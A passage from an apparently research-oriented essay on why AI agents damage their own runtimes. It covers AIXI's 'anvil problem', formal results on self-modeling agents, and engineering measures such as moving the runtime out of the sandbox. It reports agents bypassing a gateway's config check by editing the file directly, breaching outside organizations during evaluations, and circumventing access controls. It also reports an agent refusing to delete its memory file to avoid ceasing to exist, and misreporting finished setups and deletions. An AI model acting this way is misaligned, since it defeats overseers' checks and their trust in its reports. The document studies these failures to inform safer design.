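2. The shell starts `taskkill`. The `IM` option selects processes by program name, and `F` ends them by force, with no chance to save their work.
3. The operating system finds every process called `python.exe`. These include the duplicates, any experiments still in progress and the program running the agent.
4. The operating system ends all of them.
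5. Nothing is left to send the command's result back to the model, so the model never receives another prompt.

This is the closest published software counterpart to the anvil problem. AIXI plans as if it will still choose well after the anvil lands. The plan to "start fresh" also had later steps that needed an agent to carry them out.

The command did far less damage than an anvil would. It could not affect the weights on Anthropic's servers, and, judging by the labels in the paper, the researchers later resumed the same trial. But because the command ended the agent's own process, the agent got no response from the shell, its usual means of noticing a mistake. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, found that agents themselves corrected about a fifth of operational errors, such as wrong paths and malformed commands, often because the shell's response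 exposed the error at once.

Whether this was a self-model error depends on what the agent expected. It may have lacked the fact that a Python program was running it, or it may have known this and still left itself out when it predicted the command's effect. It probably did not shut itself down knowingly, since it meant to continue working. To separate the first two explanations, researchers could show the agent the same list of processes from another machine, where a Python program runs a different agent, and ask what the command would do.

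The resumed trial gives some support to a more general explanation. The agent started a training job and checked its log at least six times over about eight hours. It noticed that the log had stopped growing at 12:57 but decided that the output was probably waiting in a buffer. The training had crashed. An agent that misjudges processes this badly could end its own process by accident, even if it reasons about itself no worse than it reasons about other processes.

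Garikaparthi and colleagues saw one such shutdown in more than 35 trials. If the trials were independent, one case in 35 would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 15% per trial.

### Six agents and their machines

The six agents in Shapira and colleagues' study, *Agents of Chaos*, had much wider access. Each had a virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, and some had administrator rights. All six ran on OpenClaw. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers tested the agents for two weeks in February 2026. The study deliberately went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly, so its conditions were harsher than those of recommended use.

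Ash's reset of its own email, described earlier, was one of several cases in which an agent damaged or misreported its installation. In another, a researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into its checklist file and then watch the file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it left the scripts running and offered to build a bigger version.

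Shapira and colleagues cite this case as evidence that the agents had no self-model, because they created permanent processes without being aware of it. Ash's answer counts against a strong version of that claim. Ash had the relevant knowledge about its own machine and gave it when asked, but did not use it before acting or act on it afterwards.

A researcher who owned neither Doug nor Mira asked each agent to remember all their conversations, and each began a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB. After the tenth, the mail server stopped working normally. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents had no concept of their own resource limits.

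The evidence for this is weak. Ten attachments come to about 100 MB, half a percent of a 20 GB disk, and text files of conversations would add very little, so a full disk is an unlikely cause. The researcher, not the agents, produced most of the data. The agents did fail to tell their owner that a stranger was using his storage. If they had never checked how much space they had, they would have lacked the same fact about any other machine. Their designers had made a boundary assumption too, since anyone who could send an email could use up the agent's resources.

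A better candidate for a self-model error came from a dispute over privacy. Ash had named six researchers in a public post, and one of them, Alex, rejected each remedy Ash offered and demanded a larger one. Ash eventually agreed to leave the chat server, though only an administrator could remove it. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it.

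Ash's promise was a prediction about its own behavior that did not account for its runtime. Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have kept replying if it had no way to opt out. This explains the replies but not the promise, which a well-calibrated agent would not have made. However, Ash may have been repeating what an embarrassed person would say, with no settled expectation about what it would do. Mira similarly promised Doug that it would stop granting a researcher's requests about files. The researchers found no record of this policy in Mira's memory files, so it might not have carried over to a later session.

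During the same dispute, Ash deleted the researchers' names from its memory files and said that the record was gone. Another researcher discovered that the names were still in its current context. When challenged, Ash accurately explained the difference between stored memory and the current conversation. As with the background scripts, it could describe how its installation worked but did not apply that knowledge when it made the claim.

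Ash also refused Alex's demand that it delete its main memory file, saying that this would make it "cease existing as a coherent agent". This reason ties the agent's continuation to a file on disk, a link that AIXI cannot represent. A few days later, a researcher opened a new private channel under the name of Ash's owner and told Ash to delete all its persistent files, including its memory, tool settings and persona. Ash complied. It had seen through the same disguise in a shared channel by checking the account's permanent ID, but in the new channel it relied on the name and tone. Ash seems not to have known who was asking. Its earlier refusal suggests that it could have foreseen what the deletion would do, though that knowledge may not have carried over into the new session.

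Other misreports look like routine troubleshooting. Ash told a researcher that his emails had arrived empty, then suggested that a mail service on its machine was not running. When he pressed it to check, it found several facts about its installation that it had lacked: the service was running, its usual mail program was hanging, and its automatic mail checker had stopped more than ten hours earlier. It switched to another tool and answered him, about forty minutes after his first complaint.

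Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy, which is the closest case to a natural version of the sorting test. Ash, which was watching and also ran on Kimi K2.5, correctly diagnosed that Flux was reading its own messages. A self-model error would look like this, with the same weights producing a correct account of another agent but not of the agent itself. However, the two agents had different histories and may have seen the messages presented differently, and Flux resolved its confusion within about six minutes.

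Shapira and colleagues argue that, on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, the agents took actions suited to level 4 with the understanding of level 2. A level 3 agent would notice when a task exceeded its competence and hand it to a person. By the sorting test, the cases are more mixed than this diagnosis suggests. Ash's promise of silence and Flux's confusion are plausible self-model errors, but most of the other cases involve missing facts, unused knowledge or misplaced trust.

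### Reports from everyday use

Accounts from outside the laboratory are harder to assess. *i broke the gateway* is a post written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, and its authorship is unverified. It describes an agent that took down every agent on its gateway, the part of the runtime that connects models to chat services and tools, by editing the gateway's program files. Two days later, the agent tried to change a setting, and the gateway rejected the change as invalid because the setting belonged one level higher in the configuration file. The agent got around the check by editing the file directly.

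Such an edit can disable an agent completely. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway may fail to start if its configuration file is invalid, and the agent then cannot run to repair the file. If the post is accurate, the agent knew it was working on its own gateway but had the wrong location for a setting. According to the post, the cause was a habit of working around safety checks without finding out why they had failed.

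*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) offers a similar explanation based on controlled tests. The researchers exposed several agents, including OpenAI's Codex, to ordinary obstacles such as missing files and unreachable websites. The paper reports that these errors routinely escalated into unsafe behavior as the agents tried to recover and finish the task. It suggests that developers have optimized agents to complete tasks but have not sufficiently limited how the agents recover from errors.

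An agent eager to get past an obstacle may use drastic commands whatever it believes about itself. This is an alternative to the explanation that agents damage themselves because they misunderstand themselves. Ash reset its email after finding that it had no tool for deleting a message, and the research agent ended every Python process after finding a confusing list of them. Both causes can also contribute to the same failure, if eagerness leads an agent to a drastic command and a poor self-model keeps it from noticing that the command will affect it.

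Larger collections of reports show that agents do damage their hosts, but not how often. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports from users of coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations and 24 involved damage that stopped a computer or software pipeline from working, with some reports counted in more than one category. In one case, an agent saw a process using 401% of a processor core and responded by starting more servers.

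Those 547 reports cannot show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions were uneventful and users are more likely to report a disaster than a nuisance. The category for damaged machines also does not separate harm to the agent's own runtime from other harm. Al Hasan and Biswas excluded several agent frameworks because their reports were mainly about faults in the tools, but if an agent broke its own runtime, its user might have reported it as such a fault.

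Studies that count all runs can give rates, although none of those available directly measures self-inflicted damage. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested whether coding agents stayed within the bounds of their tasks. On system tasks, they made unrequested changes to the computing environment, such as installing software packages, in up to 53% of cases. Most of these changes could be harmless to the agent. The figure is better evidence of exposure than of damage, since each unrequested change to a host is another chance to alter something the agent's runtime needs.

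In the study of real sessions, by contrast, operational errors were the rarest problem recorded, at 2.87%. Agents went beyond the user's request more often, at 10.2%. If self-inflicted shutdowns were common in everyday coding, operational errors would probably be more frequent, although a session that ends abruptly may leave little evidence of why it ended.

### Skill with computers and knowledge of self

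In some of the most serious incidents of 2026, agents used their surroundings skillfully. OpenAI found in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents had likely carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

These incidents are evidence that agents can know a good deal about the computers around them, since getting from a test environment into another organization's systems requires a fairly accurate picture of the machines and networks in between. They are also evidence that the designers' boundary assumptions failed, because the agents affected the world through channels that the evaluations were not meant to provide.

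Garikaparthi and colleagues describe a small version of the same failure. When Claude Code could not generate some data it needed, it searched the disk, found five folders left by earlier agents, and copied about 6 MB of their results into its own workspace. The designers had wrongly assumed that each trial was separate, and they closed the gap before the final runs. Al Hasan and Biswas found 100 reports of agents getting around access controls, in one case by following a file path out of the permitted folder.

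An agent can have this kind of skill without having a good model of itself. A Cartesian agent could learn to escape a sandbox by treating it as an obstacle in its environment and discovering which actions get past it. AIXI can model locks, networks and guards in any amount of detail, but it doesn't believe that one of the machines on the network computes its own choices. An agent could therefore map a network perfectly and still run a command that shuts down the machine it depends on.

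Even so, the incidents show that the ignorance has limits. Language models learn about processes, permissions and servers from text written by people who manage them, and that text also covers the software that runs agents. An agent with this knowledge only has to recognize that a particular process is the one running it. Failing to recognize this is a narrower fault than AIXI's, and a single line in the prompt might correct it.

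### Are these just operator mistakes?

A skeptic can reply that human administrators do the same things. An administrator tightening the firewall on a distant server may cut off her own connection. She knows that her connection passes through the firewall, but she was thinking about everyone else's traffic and briefly left herself out of her model of the system. Nobody would conclude that she believes her mind stands outside the physical world. On this view, agents damage their hosts because administration is difficult and they are sometimes careless, and naturalized induction has nothing to do with it.

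The firewall example shows that one accident fits either reading. The readings differ in what they predict about many accidents. Ordinary carelessness should affect all processes of the same kind, whether or not one of them runs the agent. A blind spot about itself should make the agent worse at protecting its own process than at protecting an equally important one that belongs to something else. A suitable measure is

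$$R=\frac{d_{\text{self}}/n_{\text{self}}}{d_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{self}}$ is the number of tasks in which a tempting mistake would damage the agent's own runtime, and $d_{\text{self}}$ is the number of those tasks in which the agent makes the mistake. The other two terms are the same counts for tasks in which the mistake would damage another agent that the job needs.

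Suppose researchers set 1,000 clean-up tasks of each kind. If the agent ends its own process 30 times and the other agent's 28 times, *R* is about 1.1, and the agent is careless with processes in general. If the counts are 30 and 3, *R* is 10, which would be strong evidence of a blind spot. Counts of 3 and 30 would show that the agent protects its own process better than the other agent's. That would refute the claim that it is ignorant of its own process, but an agent that guards its own process may also resist being shut down.

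A high *R* could still come from a missing fact, such as the agent's own process number. Researchers could test this by repeating the tasks with that number in the prompt. If the errors disappeared, the agent had lacked only the fact. If the agent could state its process number but still ended that process, it would be failing to use the fact when planning.

Human administrators could provide a baseline by doing matching tasks in which the tempting mistake would cut either their own connection or a colleague's. If their *R* were also well above 1, even a real blind spot in agents would be no greater than the one people show. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Garikaparthi and colleagues aimed to make these comparisons. Both groups worked from detailed records of what their agents did. Such records can show that an accident happened, but they seldom show what the agent would have predicted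 for a machine that was not its own.

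## Can an agent learn from experience that it is part of the world?

An agent may shut down its own machine because it lacks the right kind of hypothesis about itself, or only because it lacks practice. If practice is enough, designers can train agents to look after their hardware without first solving naturalized induction. The debate over whether training is enough began with AIXI, which is defined precisely enough to work out mathematically what training can and cannot change.

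### Warnings, magnets and a simulated hell

In Bensinger's 2014 dialogue, AIXI's fictional defender, Xia, proposes changing the agent's rewards instead of its hypotheses. Trainers would lower the agent's reward slightly whenever it began to lift an anvil over its head, and raise it for each step away from the rim of a volcano. An agent that expects low reward near a danger will keep away, whether or not it understands that the danger could destroy it.

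Bensinger replies that some dangers come without warning. Trainers can punish a robot that is curing cancer for going anywhere near a cliff, because it has no work to do there. But a robot that rescues climbers must work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal, so trainers cannot let it learn from that mistake.

Xia then suggests a long phase of harmless tampering in a controlled laboratory. For example, engineers would hold a magnet to one fuse, and the agent would see its right arm slow down. After many such experiments, it would know which changes to its hardware go with which changes in its behavior, and the engineers could release it. They could teach it to upgrade itself in the same way, by rewarding anything that looked like an improvement.

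One of Bensinger's three objections is that the agent learns what its trainers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. If the agent expects its trainers to overlook an exotic threat, it expects no punishment for exposing itself to that threat and has no reason to avoid it.

He also objects that the agent learns to expect only small, brief punishments. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that a reward of 1,000 lies at the bottom of a cliff, and has learned to expect a penalty of 5 for jumping. Because it expects to continue its work afterwards, it counts no other loss and values jumping at 0.01 × 1,000 − 5 = 5. To deter the agent in every such case, the expected penalty might have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn, and avoiding that penalty might then dominate everything it does.

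The last objection concerns supervision. The agent notices that a trainer's hand moves towards the button before each punishment, and it suspects that the punishments will stop when nobody is there to press it. If it gets a chance to test this alone, it will find that the punishments do stop.

Xia also suggests deleting every hypothesis in which rewards continue after signs of imminent death, but someone would have to list every pattern of pixels that a camera might show before a fatal accident. Another of Xia's patches is to start the agent in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger thinks that a false belief strong enough to stop the agent from ever testing it would probably distort the agent's other beliefs, and that the belief would fade if the agent did test it.

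These objections are stronger against punishments than against tampering. A magnet slows the arm whether or not a trainer is watching, and regardless of what anyone considers dangerous. Whether AIXI could learn from the magnet depends on how it would record what happened.

### Dangers nobody has tried

An AIXI specialist replied anonymously that Bensinger was asking too much of the agent, because any learner, including a human, might not know that an anvil is dangerous until one lands on it. The specialist also saw no real difference between percepts that end and percepts that stay blank forever with the worst possible reward, and AIXI's hypotheses include worlds where percepts stay blank in this way.

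The specialist did not think tampering was a problem either. Suppose that after step 718, AIXI stretches out its right arm whenever it chooses to stretch out its left. A world with that rule is still computable, so AIXI can learn it like any other computable environment.

The specialist's reply is correct that some knowledge comes only from experience. But a neighbor's accident can teach a learner about a danger it has never experienced itself. Bensinger complained that AIXI cannot learn this way, and the reply does not show that it can.

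### An agent that recomputes its past

Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would leave the anvil alone. Cole Wyeth disagreed for some time, until the two discovered that they were assuming different definitions of how AIXI behaves after something interferes with its actions. Such tampering produces *off-policy* histories, which contain actions that AIXI's policy would not have chosen. AIXI's formula determines its behavior only for histories that its policy could produce.

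Letting the agent read the true record and choose the best next action would fill the gap, but it would not teach the agent about interference with its own commands. Suppose AIXI's policy calls for moving the arm left, but a magnet on the processor changes the command to "right". The record contains "right", followed by a view of the arm moving right, so nothing in it is surprising. Wyeth compares the agent to someone who takes over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game. The friend's bad moves reveal nothing about the rules of the game, and in the same way the changed command teaches the agent nothing about the magnet.

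In Wyeth's alternative, the agent ignores the recorded actions and uses its percepts to work out what it would have done at each step:

$$a^*(e)_t=\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}}\big(a^*(e)_{<t},\,e_{<t}\big),\qquad \pi^{\mathrm{off}}(a_{<t},\,e_{<t})=\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}}\big(a^*(e)_{<t},\,e_{<t}\big)$$

Here $a_{<t}$ and $e_{<t}$ are the actual actions and percepts before time *t*, and $a^*(e)$ is the list of actions AIXI would have chosen given those percepts. The calculation starts at the first step, where there is no history, and works forward. In the example, the agent computes "left" but sees the arm move right. If 20 out of 1,000 movements go wrong in this way, all while a magnet is on the casing, a simple explanation is that the magnet interferes with the agent's actions.

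With enough harmless tampering, the agent could learn in detail how the state of its processor affects what its body does. It would then predict that crushing the processor would spoil every later action, perhaps leaving it with no further reward. It would therefore expect less reward if it dropped the anvil, even though it still could not believe that the processor computes its choices.

Wyeth thinks such an agent would still believe that its choices affect the arm when nothing is interfering with the processor, rather than conclude that the processor alone controls the arm. In that case the recomputed choices predict the arm's movements perfectly, while predicting them from the processor's physics would be extremely difficult.

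Wyeth also proved an equivalence. Let $\mu$ be the environment and let *f* be the rule by which tampering turns attempted actions into actual ones. Let $\mu_f$ be a combined environment that receives the attempted action, applies *f* and then responds. The tampered agent in $\mu$ receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as an untampered AIXI in $\mu_f$, so their expected rewards are equal:

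$$V^{\,f\circ\pi^{\mathrm{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

Interference with the agent's brain is then equivalent to a faulty controller. If *f* is computable, AIXI can learn about the fault as it learns about the rest of its environment. The specialist's claim about tampering therefore holds for an agent that recomputes its actions, but not for one that relies on the recorded ones.

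The equivalence is to AIXI, which can still ruin itself through ignorance. Engineers would have to do the harmless tampering before giving the agent powerful actuators. In addition, the rule *f* changes only actions. The agent reconstructs its past from its percepts, so it still cannot represent the flipped memory cell that turned a stored reading of 71 into 103.

The theorem does not cover agents with limited computing power either. A real machine could only approximate the best action, and more computing power would improve the approximation. The machine might then see its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted and seek more computing power to prevent further corruption, but Wyeth could not prove this. A reader suggested that a machine would find it easier to foresee the effects of losing computing power than of gaining it, because it cannot simulate a much more capable version of itself.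 Wyeth agreed that this was an open question.

Wyeth also suspects that his agent can learn about its embeddedness only when something interferes with its own performance, not merely by observing that computers exist. If so, the agent still could not learn from a neighbor's accident. He is unsure whether this would matter in practice.

### Do people manage without pain?

Hutter is optimistic partly because people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine, so a dualist agent might too. One reader of Wyeth's work objected that people also feel pain. Those who cannot feel it may poke themselves in the eye until they go blind, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on an injured foot until it needs amputation. If pain is what protects people, then humans did not solve the anvil problem by reasoning, and we should not expect an agent that lacks pain to solve it that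 way either.

Wyeth replied that his argument was not about people without pain. He thought a pain signal would be wise. Designers could add one without explaining to the agent what its body is, because sensors could lower its reward long before it understood what the signals meant. Without a pain signal, he thought engineers would have to protect the agent until it knew enough to protect itself, after which he expected a sufficiently capable agent to manage without pain.

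Bensinger also suggests that people do not drop anvils on their heads because they are naturalized reasoners. The two explanations cover different dangers. A child pulls her hand away from a hot stove without any theory of her body. People install carbon monoxide detectors because they know that the gas, which has no smell, has killed others in their sleep. Pain cannot protect anyone from a danger that gives no warning, and many threats to software give none. The research agent that ended every Python process on its machine, for example, received no signal that it was about to end its own.

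### Models that predict the agent's own actions

Off-policy AIXI keeps the Cartesian boundary and treats damage as a fault on the environment's side of it. A more direct approach removes the boundary by having the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth could find no solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, so Wyeth and Hutter looked for one.

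They studied *joint AIXI*, which applies a single universal distribution $\xi_U$ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, it asks what usually follows that action:

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history so far. Unlike in AIXI's ordinary mixture, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting what the agent does.

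Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on an environment that copies each action back as the next percept, so sending a 1 returns a 1. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule, because the probability it gives the correct percept falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. The probability it gives the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero, while AIXI's ordinary mixture keeps that probability above a positive constant. No program can generate such a sequence of actions, so the result describes the worst case, as if an adversary were choosing them.

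Normalizing the universal distribution is a small change that reverses the result. Normalization divides each percept's probability by the total for all percepts. Suppose the distribution gives 0.6 to the correct percept and 0 to the wrong one, and the remaining 0.4 is the probability that the interaction stops. Normalization then raises the correct percept's probability to 1. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalized mixture eventually learns any deterministic computable environment that never stops, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open.

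Together, the proofs trace the problem to the missing probability, not to repeated predictions of the wrong percept. The unnormalized mixture keeps assigning probability to receiving no percept at all, and so to the interaction ending, in a world where it never ends. Normalization corrects this by excluding endings. The agent could still represent its destruction as an endless series of blank percepts without reward, but it would have to learn that pattern from evidence.

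Neither result establishes how a working agent would behave. The agent would choose its own actions, and might never choose a sequence that makes its predictions fail. The positive result guarantees correct predictions only in the long run, and the agent could destroy its hardware well before then.

Wyeth and Hutter considered adversarial actions because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses. *Reflective AIXI*, developed by researchers at MIRI, removes this mismatch. Its hypotheses can use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. The agent and its environment are then equally hard to compute, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain it. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate the agent more closely the longer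 it runs. But the theory still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

*Self-AIXI* is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its later behavior and chooses the next action that looks best given that prediction. But it assumes that its policy and environment are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the other.

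*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops that assumption. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy. A universe in which two agents share code has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents of the same complexity, so it gets a higher prior probability under Occam's razor. The agent therefore expects similar agents to behave similarly. The paper uses this mainly to explain cooperation between copies, but it also lets the agent treat facts about another machine as evidence about itself, which is part of what AIXI would need to learn from a neighbor's accident.

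An agent with a broader set of hypotheses may still fail to learn the truth about itself. The same paper describes agents with *dogmatic beliefs*, such as the belief that any departure from their usual behavior leads to catastrophically low reward. An agent that believes this never departs from its habits, so it never finds out that it is wrong. Predicting its own actions can make this worse, because the agent may take a departure from habit as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. The paper also proves that agents planning a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, can fail to settle on the best response to their own beliefs even when the true universe is among their hypotheses.

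Forcing the agent to explore would correct dogmatic beliefs, but the exploration could incapacitate it. The usual mathematical standard for success is that the agent learns to act optimally in the long run. Even an incapacitated agent meets this standard, because no policy does better than any other once the agent's actions have no effect.

### Do world-models need inputs and outputs?

Cohen and Hutter challenge a more basic idea behind this research, Demski and Garrabrant's claim that embedded agents must optimize an environment that is "not of type 'function'", meaning that it does not come as a rule that turns actions into observations. Cohen and Hutter agree that the real world has no inputs or outputs, but they argue that a world-model must have them. To compare two actions, an agent has to enter each into some function and see what comes out. Alternatively, the model can output actions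 and observations together, and the agent can work out what follows each action, as joint AIXI does.

Either way, the model needs a rule that links actions to its picture of the world, and the physics in that picture does not determine the rule. Cohen and Hutter regard discomfort about this as merely aesthetic, since many successful world-models have such rules. They think a better understanding of embeddedness will not remove the need for these rules.

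The argument succeeds against one version of naturalized induction, in which the agent's world-model is just a copy of the universe. Such a model cannot represent alternatives, so it could not guide action.

Naturalized induction as a whole needs hypotheses about how the learner is physically realized. A function can include those, so such a model isn't necessary. For example, a function can take "release the anvil" as input and predict that the processor will break and that every later input will have no effect. Wyeth's $\mu_f$ is a function of this kind. AIXI is Cartesian because it cannot revise the link between its choices and the world. A naturalized agent could also have such a link, in the form of a bridge hypothesis.

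The input may also have to include more than the agent's action. In the Heating Up game, the reward depends on the heat an agent produces while working out its answer. A function with inputs and outputs could still capture this if its input were the agent's whole computation.

The harder problem is deciding what the function should return for actions the agent will not take. Joint AIXI avoids the 0/0 that arose in the choice between five and ten dollars, because the universal distribution gives every finite history nonzero probability. But if joint AIXI almost never takes a particular action, the few hypotheses that predicted that action strongly influence what it expects to follow. If those hypotheses are strange, the forecast will be strange too, which is one way dogmatic beliefs can arise. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent needs the function to return something for each alternative,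 but they do not show how an embedded agent should determine what that is.

### One life and many copies

AIXI learns from one unbroken history, which a fatal mistake ends. Developers train neural networks on large batches of separate episodes, so one copy's mistake can teach the rest:

1. A copy of the model, working on a practice machine, enters a command that ends its own process.
2. The weights survive, because the trainer keeps them on another machine.
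3. The trainer gives the failed episode a low score and adjusts the weights to make that command less likely in similar situations.
4. Every later copy starts with the adjusted weights.

The copy that shut itself down learned nothing, but its successors became more careful. The trainer connected the shutdown to the choice that caused it, so the successors did not need a bridge hypothesis to make that connection.

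The number of training episodes strongly affects whether a rare event appears at all. Suppose a fatal event happens once in 100,000 episodes. About 90% of developers who train for 10,000 episodes would never see it. In a million episodes, they should expect to see it ten times, and the chance of missing it entirely is about 1 in 22,000. Ten examples may still be too few for the agent to learn a general lesson, but developers can build practice tasks that tempt the agent. If a task makes the event 1,000 times as likely, 10,000 episodes should produce about 100 examples.

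Evolution offers some support for this remedy. Over many lives, it produced people who mostly look after themselves, without relying on a theory of embedded agency. But natural selection prepared people for the injuries their ancestors met, and training likewise prepares an agent for the kinds of damage that occur during practice. The remedy might therefore fail if a much more powerful agent faces kinds of damage that no practice machine included.

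Training also works only if it includes the failed episodes. Suppose a drastic clean-up earns a reward of 1 in 70% of episodes and kills the runtime in the other 30%, while a careful clean-up always earns 0.9. If the trainer scores the failed episodes as zero, the drastic method averages 0.7 and training favors the careful one. If the trainer discards them as technical faults, the drastic method averages 1 and training favors it. Cursor made a similar mistake when it discarded Composer's invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make them.

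The range of the rewards also matters. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that a reward-maximizer treats death as a permanent reward of zero. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards run from 0 to 1, but seeks it if they are all negative, because zero is then the best result available. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it can reverse them.

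Developers of ordinary agents could run into the same problem. Suppose they deduct 1 point for every minute an agent spends on a task and nothing after a crash. The agent would lose 30 points by finishing a 30-minute task, but only 1 by crashing after a minute. It would then learn from training to crash its runtime, even if it understood its own hardware perfectly.

Even with good scoring, the agent may learn too narrow a lesson. If every command that shut down the agent on the practice machines involved a process called `python.exe`, training could teach it to leave any process with that name running, whether or not that process runs the agent. This habit would not help on a customer's machine where the runtime has another name. Varying the names, operating systems and layouts in training would make the agent more likely to learn to identify its own process.

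An agent cannot learn from experience to avoid an event that destroys the trainer's records or every copy of the agent at once, because nobody is left to use the lesson. This is true however many copies there are.

### Learning alone after deployment

An agent that learns only from its own work on a customer's server is closer to AIXI's position. It still has what it learned in training, including what it learned about computers from its training text, but it cannot learn from its own fatal mistake because it would no longer be there afterward.

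An agent may learn very little from its own survival. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely: a routine command is perfectly safe, or the command has a 1-in-100,000 chance of destroying the agent each time it runs. After 10,000 uses without harm, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis has fallen only from 50% to 47.5%.

A larger risk is easier to detect from outside, but the agents that survive it become more confident that it doesn't exist. Suppose a command is fatal 1% of the time, and an agent starts out giving a 50% probability to the hypothesis that the command is this dangerous rather than safe. After 500 safe uses, the agent lowers that probability to 0.7%, although the next use is as risky as the first. If 1,000 agents use the command 500 times each, about seven survive, all nearly certain that it is safe, while an operator who counts the roughly 993 lost agents can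 tell that it is dangerous.

Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for AIXI. Each step AIXI survives lowers, or at best leaves unchanged, the weight it gives the true, risky environment relative to an otherwise identical safe one. In the long run, its estimate of its chance of dying falls to zero along the path it follows, whatever the true risk. It can still assign a risk of death to actions it has never taken. In their words, it learns that "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". An agent might therefore keep avoiding the anvil while growing overconfident that a dangerous habit is safe.

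If the agent also trains on its own experience after release, the same bias could change its weights. Every drastic command in its records is one it survived, so training would tend to reinforce the commands that worked and could weaken the caution it learned before release.

Connecting agents gives them much of the experience that a lone learner lacks. A thousand agents that take 10,000 actions each take 10 million in total, enough for a failure with a 1-in-100,000 chance per action to happen about 100 times. Their operator can train on those failures if each agent's records are stored where they would survive its destruction. Customers who require separate, private copies would lose this benefit.

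An agent could also test a command that may be unsafe on a spare copy of its machine. This works only if the agent treats what happens to the copy as evidence of what would happen to itself, an inference AIXI cannot make. A language model may well make it, having learned from its training text that identical computers behave alike.

A lone agent can also ask for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study agents that learn to imitate a demonstrator in environments that never restart, where one mistake during learning can completely change what happens next. The imitator starts with no knowledge and can ask what the demonstrator would do. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability is also limited with the imitator in charge. The imitator's questions quickly become less frequent.

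An agent that imitated a careful administrator in this way could avoid ending its own process even if it didn't know which process that was, because the administrator would not have ended it. But the agent would be only as careful as the administrator, who would have to be available to answer, especially early on. The guarantee also applies only to imitation, so it doesn't cover an agent that departs from the administrator's methods to earn higher rewards.

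## Can engineers keep the agent separate from its own machinery?

The research agent that ended every Python process shut itself down because its runtime was one of those processes. If the runtime had been on another machine, it would have survived the command, whatever the agent believed about itself. Engineers can similarly isolate the other things an agent depends on from its mistakes, and back up whatever they have to leave exposed. The agent would then not need to understand its own hardware, just as an episodic chat model doesn't.

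### Moving the runtime out of reach

Anthropic at first ran its hosted agents with everything in one container, an isolated environment on a server with its own files and processes. A container that failed took the whole session with it, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains. The company then split the system into three parts. The runtime calls the model and passes on its commands. The sandbox, a separate container, executes the commands and holds the files the agent works on. A log outside both records every event. If an agent in this system made the research agent's mistake, the accident would go differently:

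1. The runtime passes the command to the sandbox.
2. The command ends every Python process there, and the sandbox may fail.
3. The runtime, which is elsewhere, catches the failure and reports it to the model as an error.
4. The model can try again, and the runtime can build a new sandbox from a standard recipe.

The model survives the accident and receives it as another percept, whereas the anvil destroys AIXI. If the runtime itself crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes the same separation and treats running both parts in one container as a convenience for prototypes.

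Separating the runtime is one of six common measures, and each addresses a different self-model error.

| Measure | Self-model error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Run the runtime on another machine | The agent overlooks that a process it is about to stop is running it | Prevents the damage |
| Keep memory outside the agent, in readable versions | It expects to remember what its summary leaves out | Makes the loss recoverable |
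| Report time, budget and context use | It misjudges how much it can still do | Prevents the error if the agent uses the figures |
| Take snapshots | It doesn't foresee that a change will disable its own workspace | Makes the damage recoverable |
| Limit permissions | It expects to work normally after deleting its own instructions | Prevents the deletion |
| Restart after failure | It plans as though nothing could interrupt it | Makes the interruption recoverable |

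Only the reports work by informing the agent; the other measures protect it without correcting its beliefs, though they can change its surroundings so that those beliefs are less wrong. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the sandbox as a cognitive boundary as well as a security fence, because it changes what the model must reason about. If the sandbox contains no part of the runtime, an agent is correct to assume that none of the processes it sees is running it. The Cartesian picture of an agent separate from its environment is then nearly true, whereas it fails for a machine that could drop a nearby anvil on itself.

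### Memory with a history

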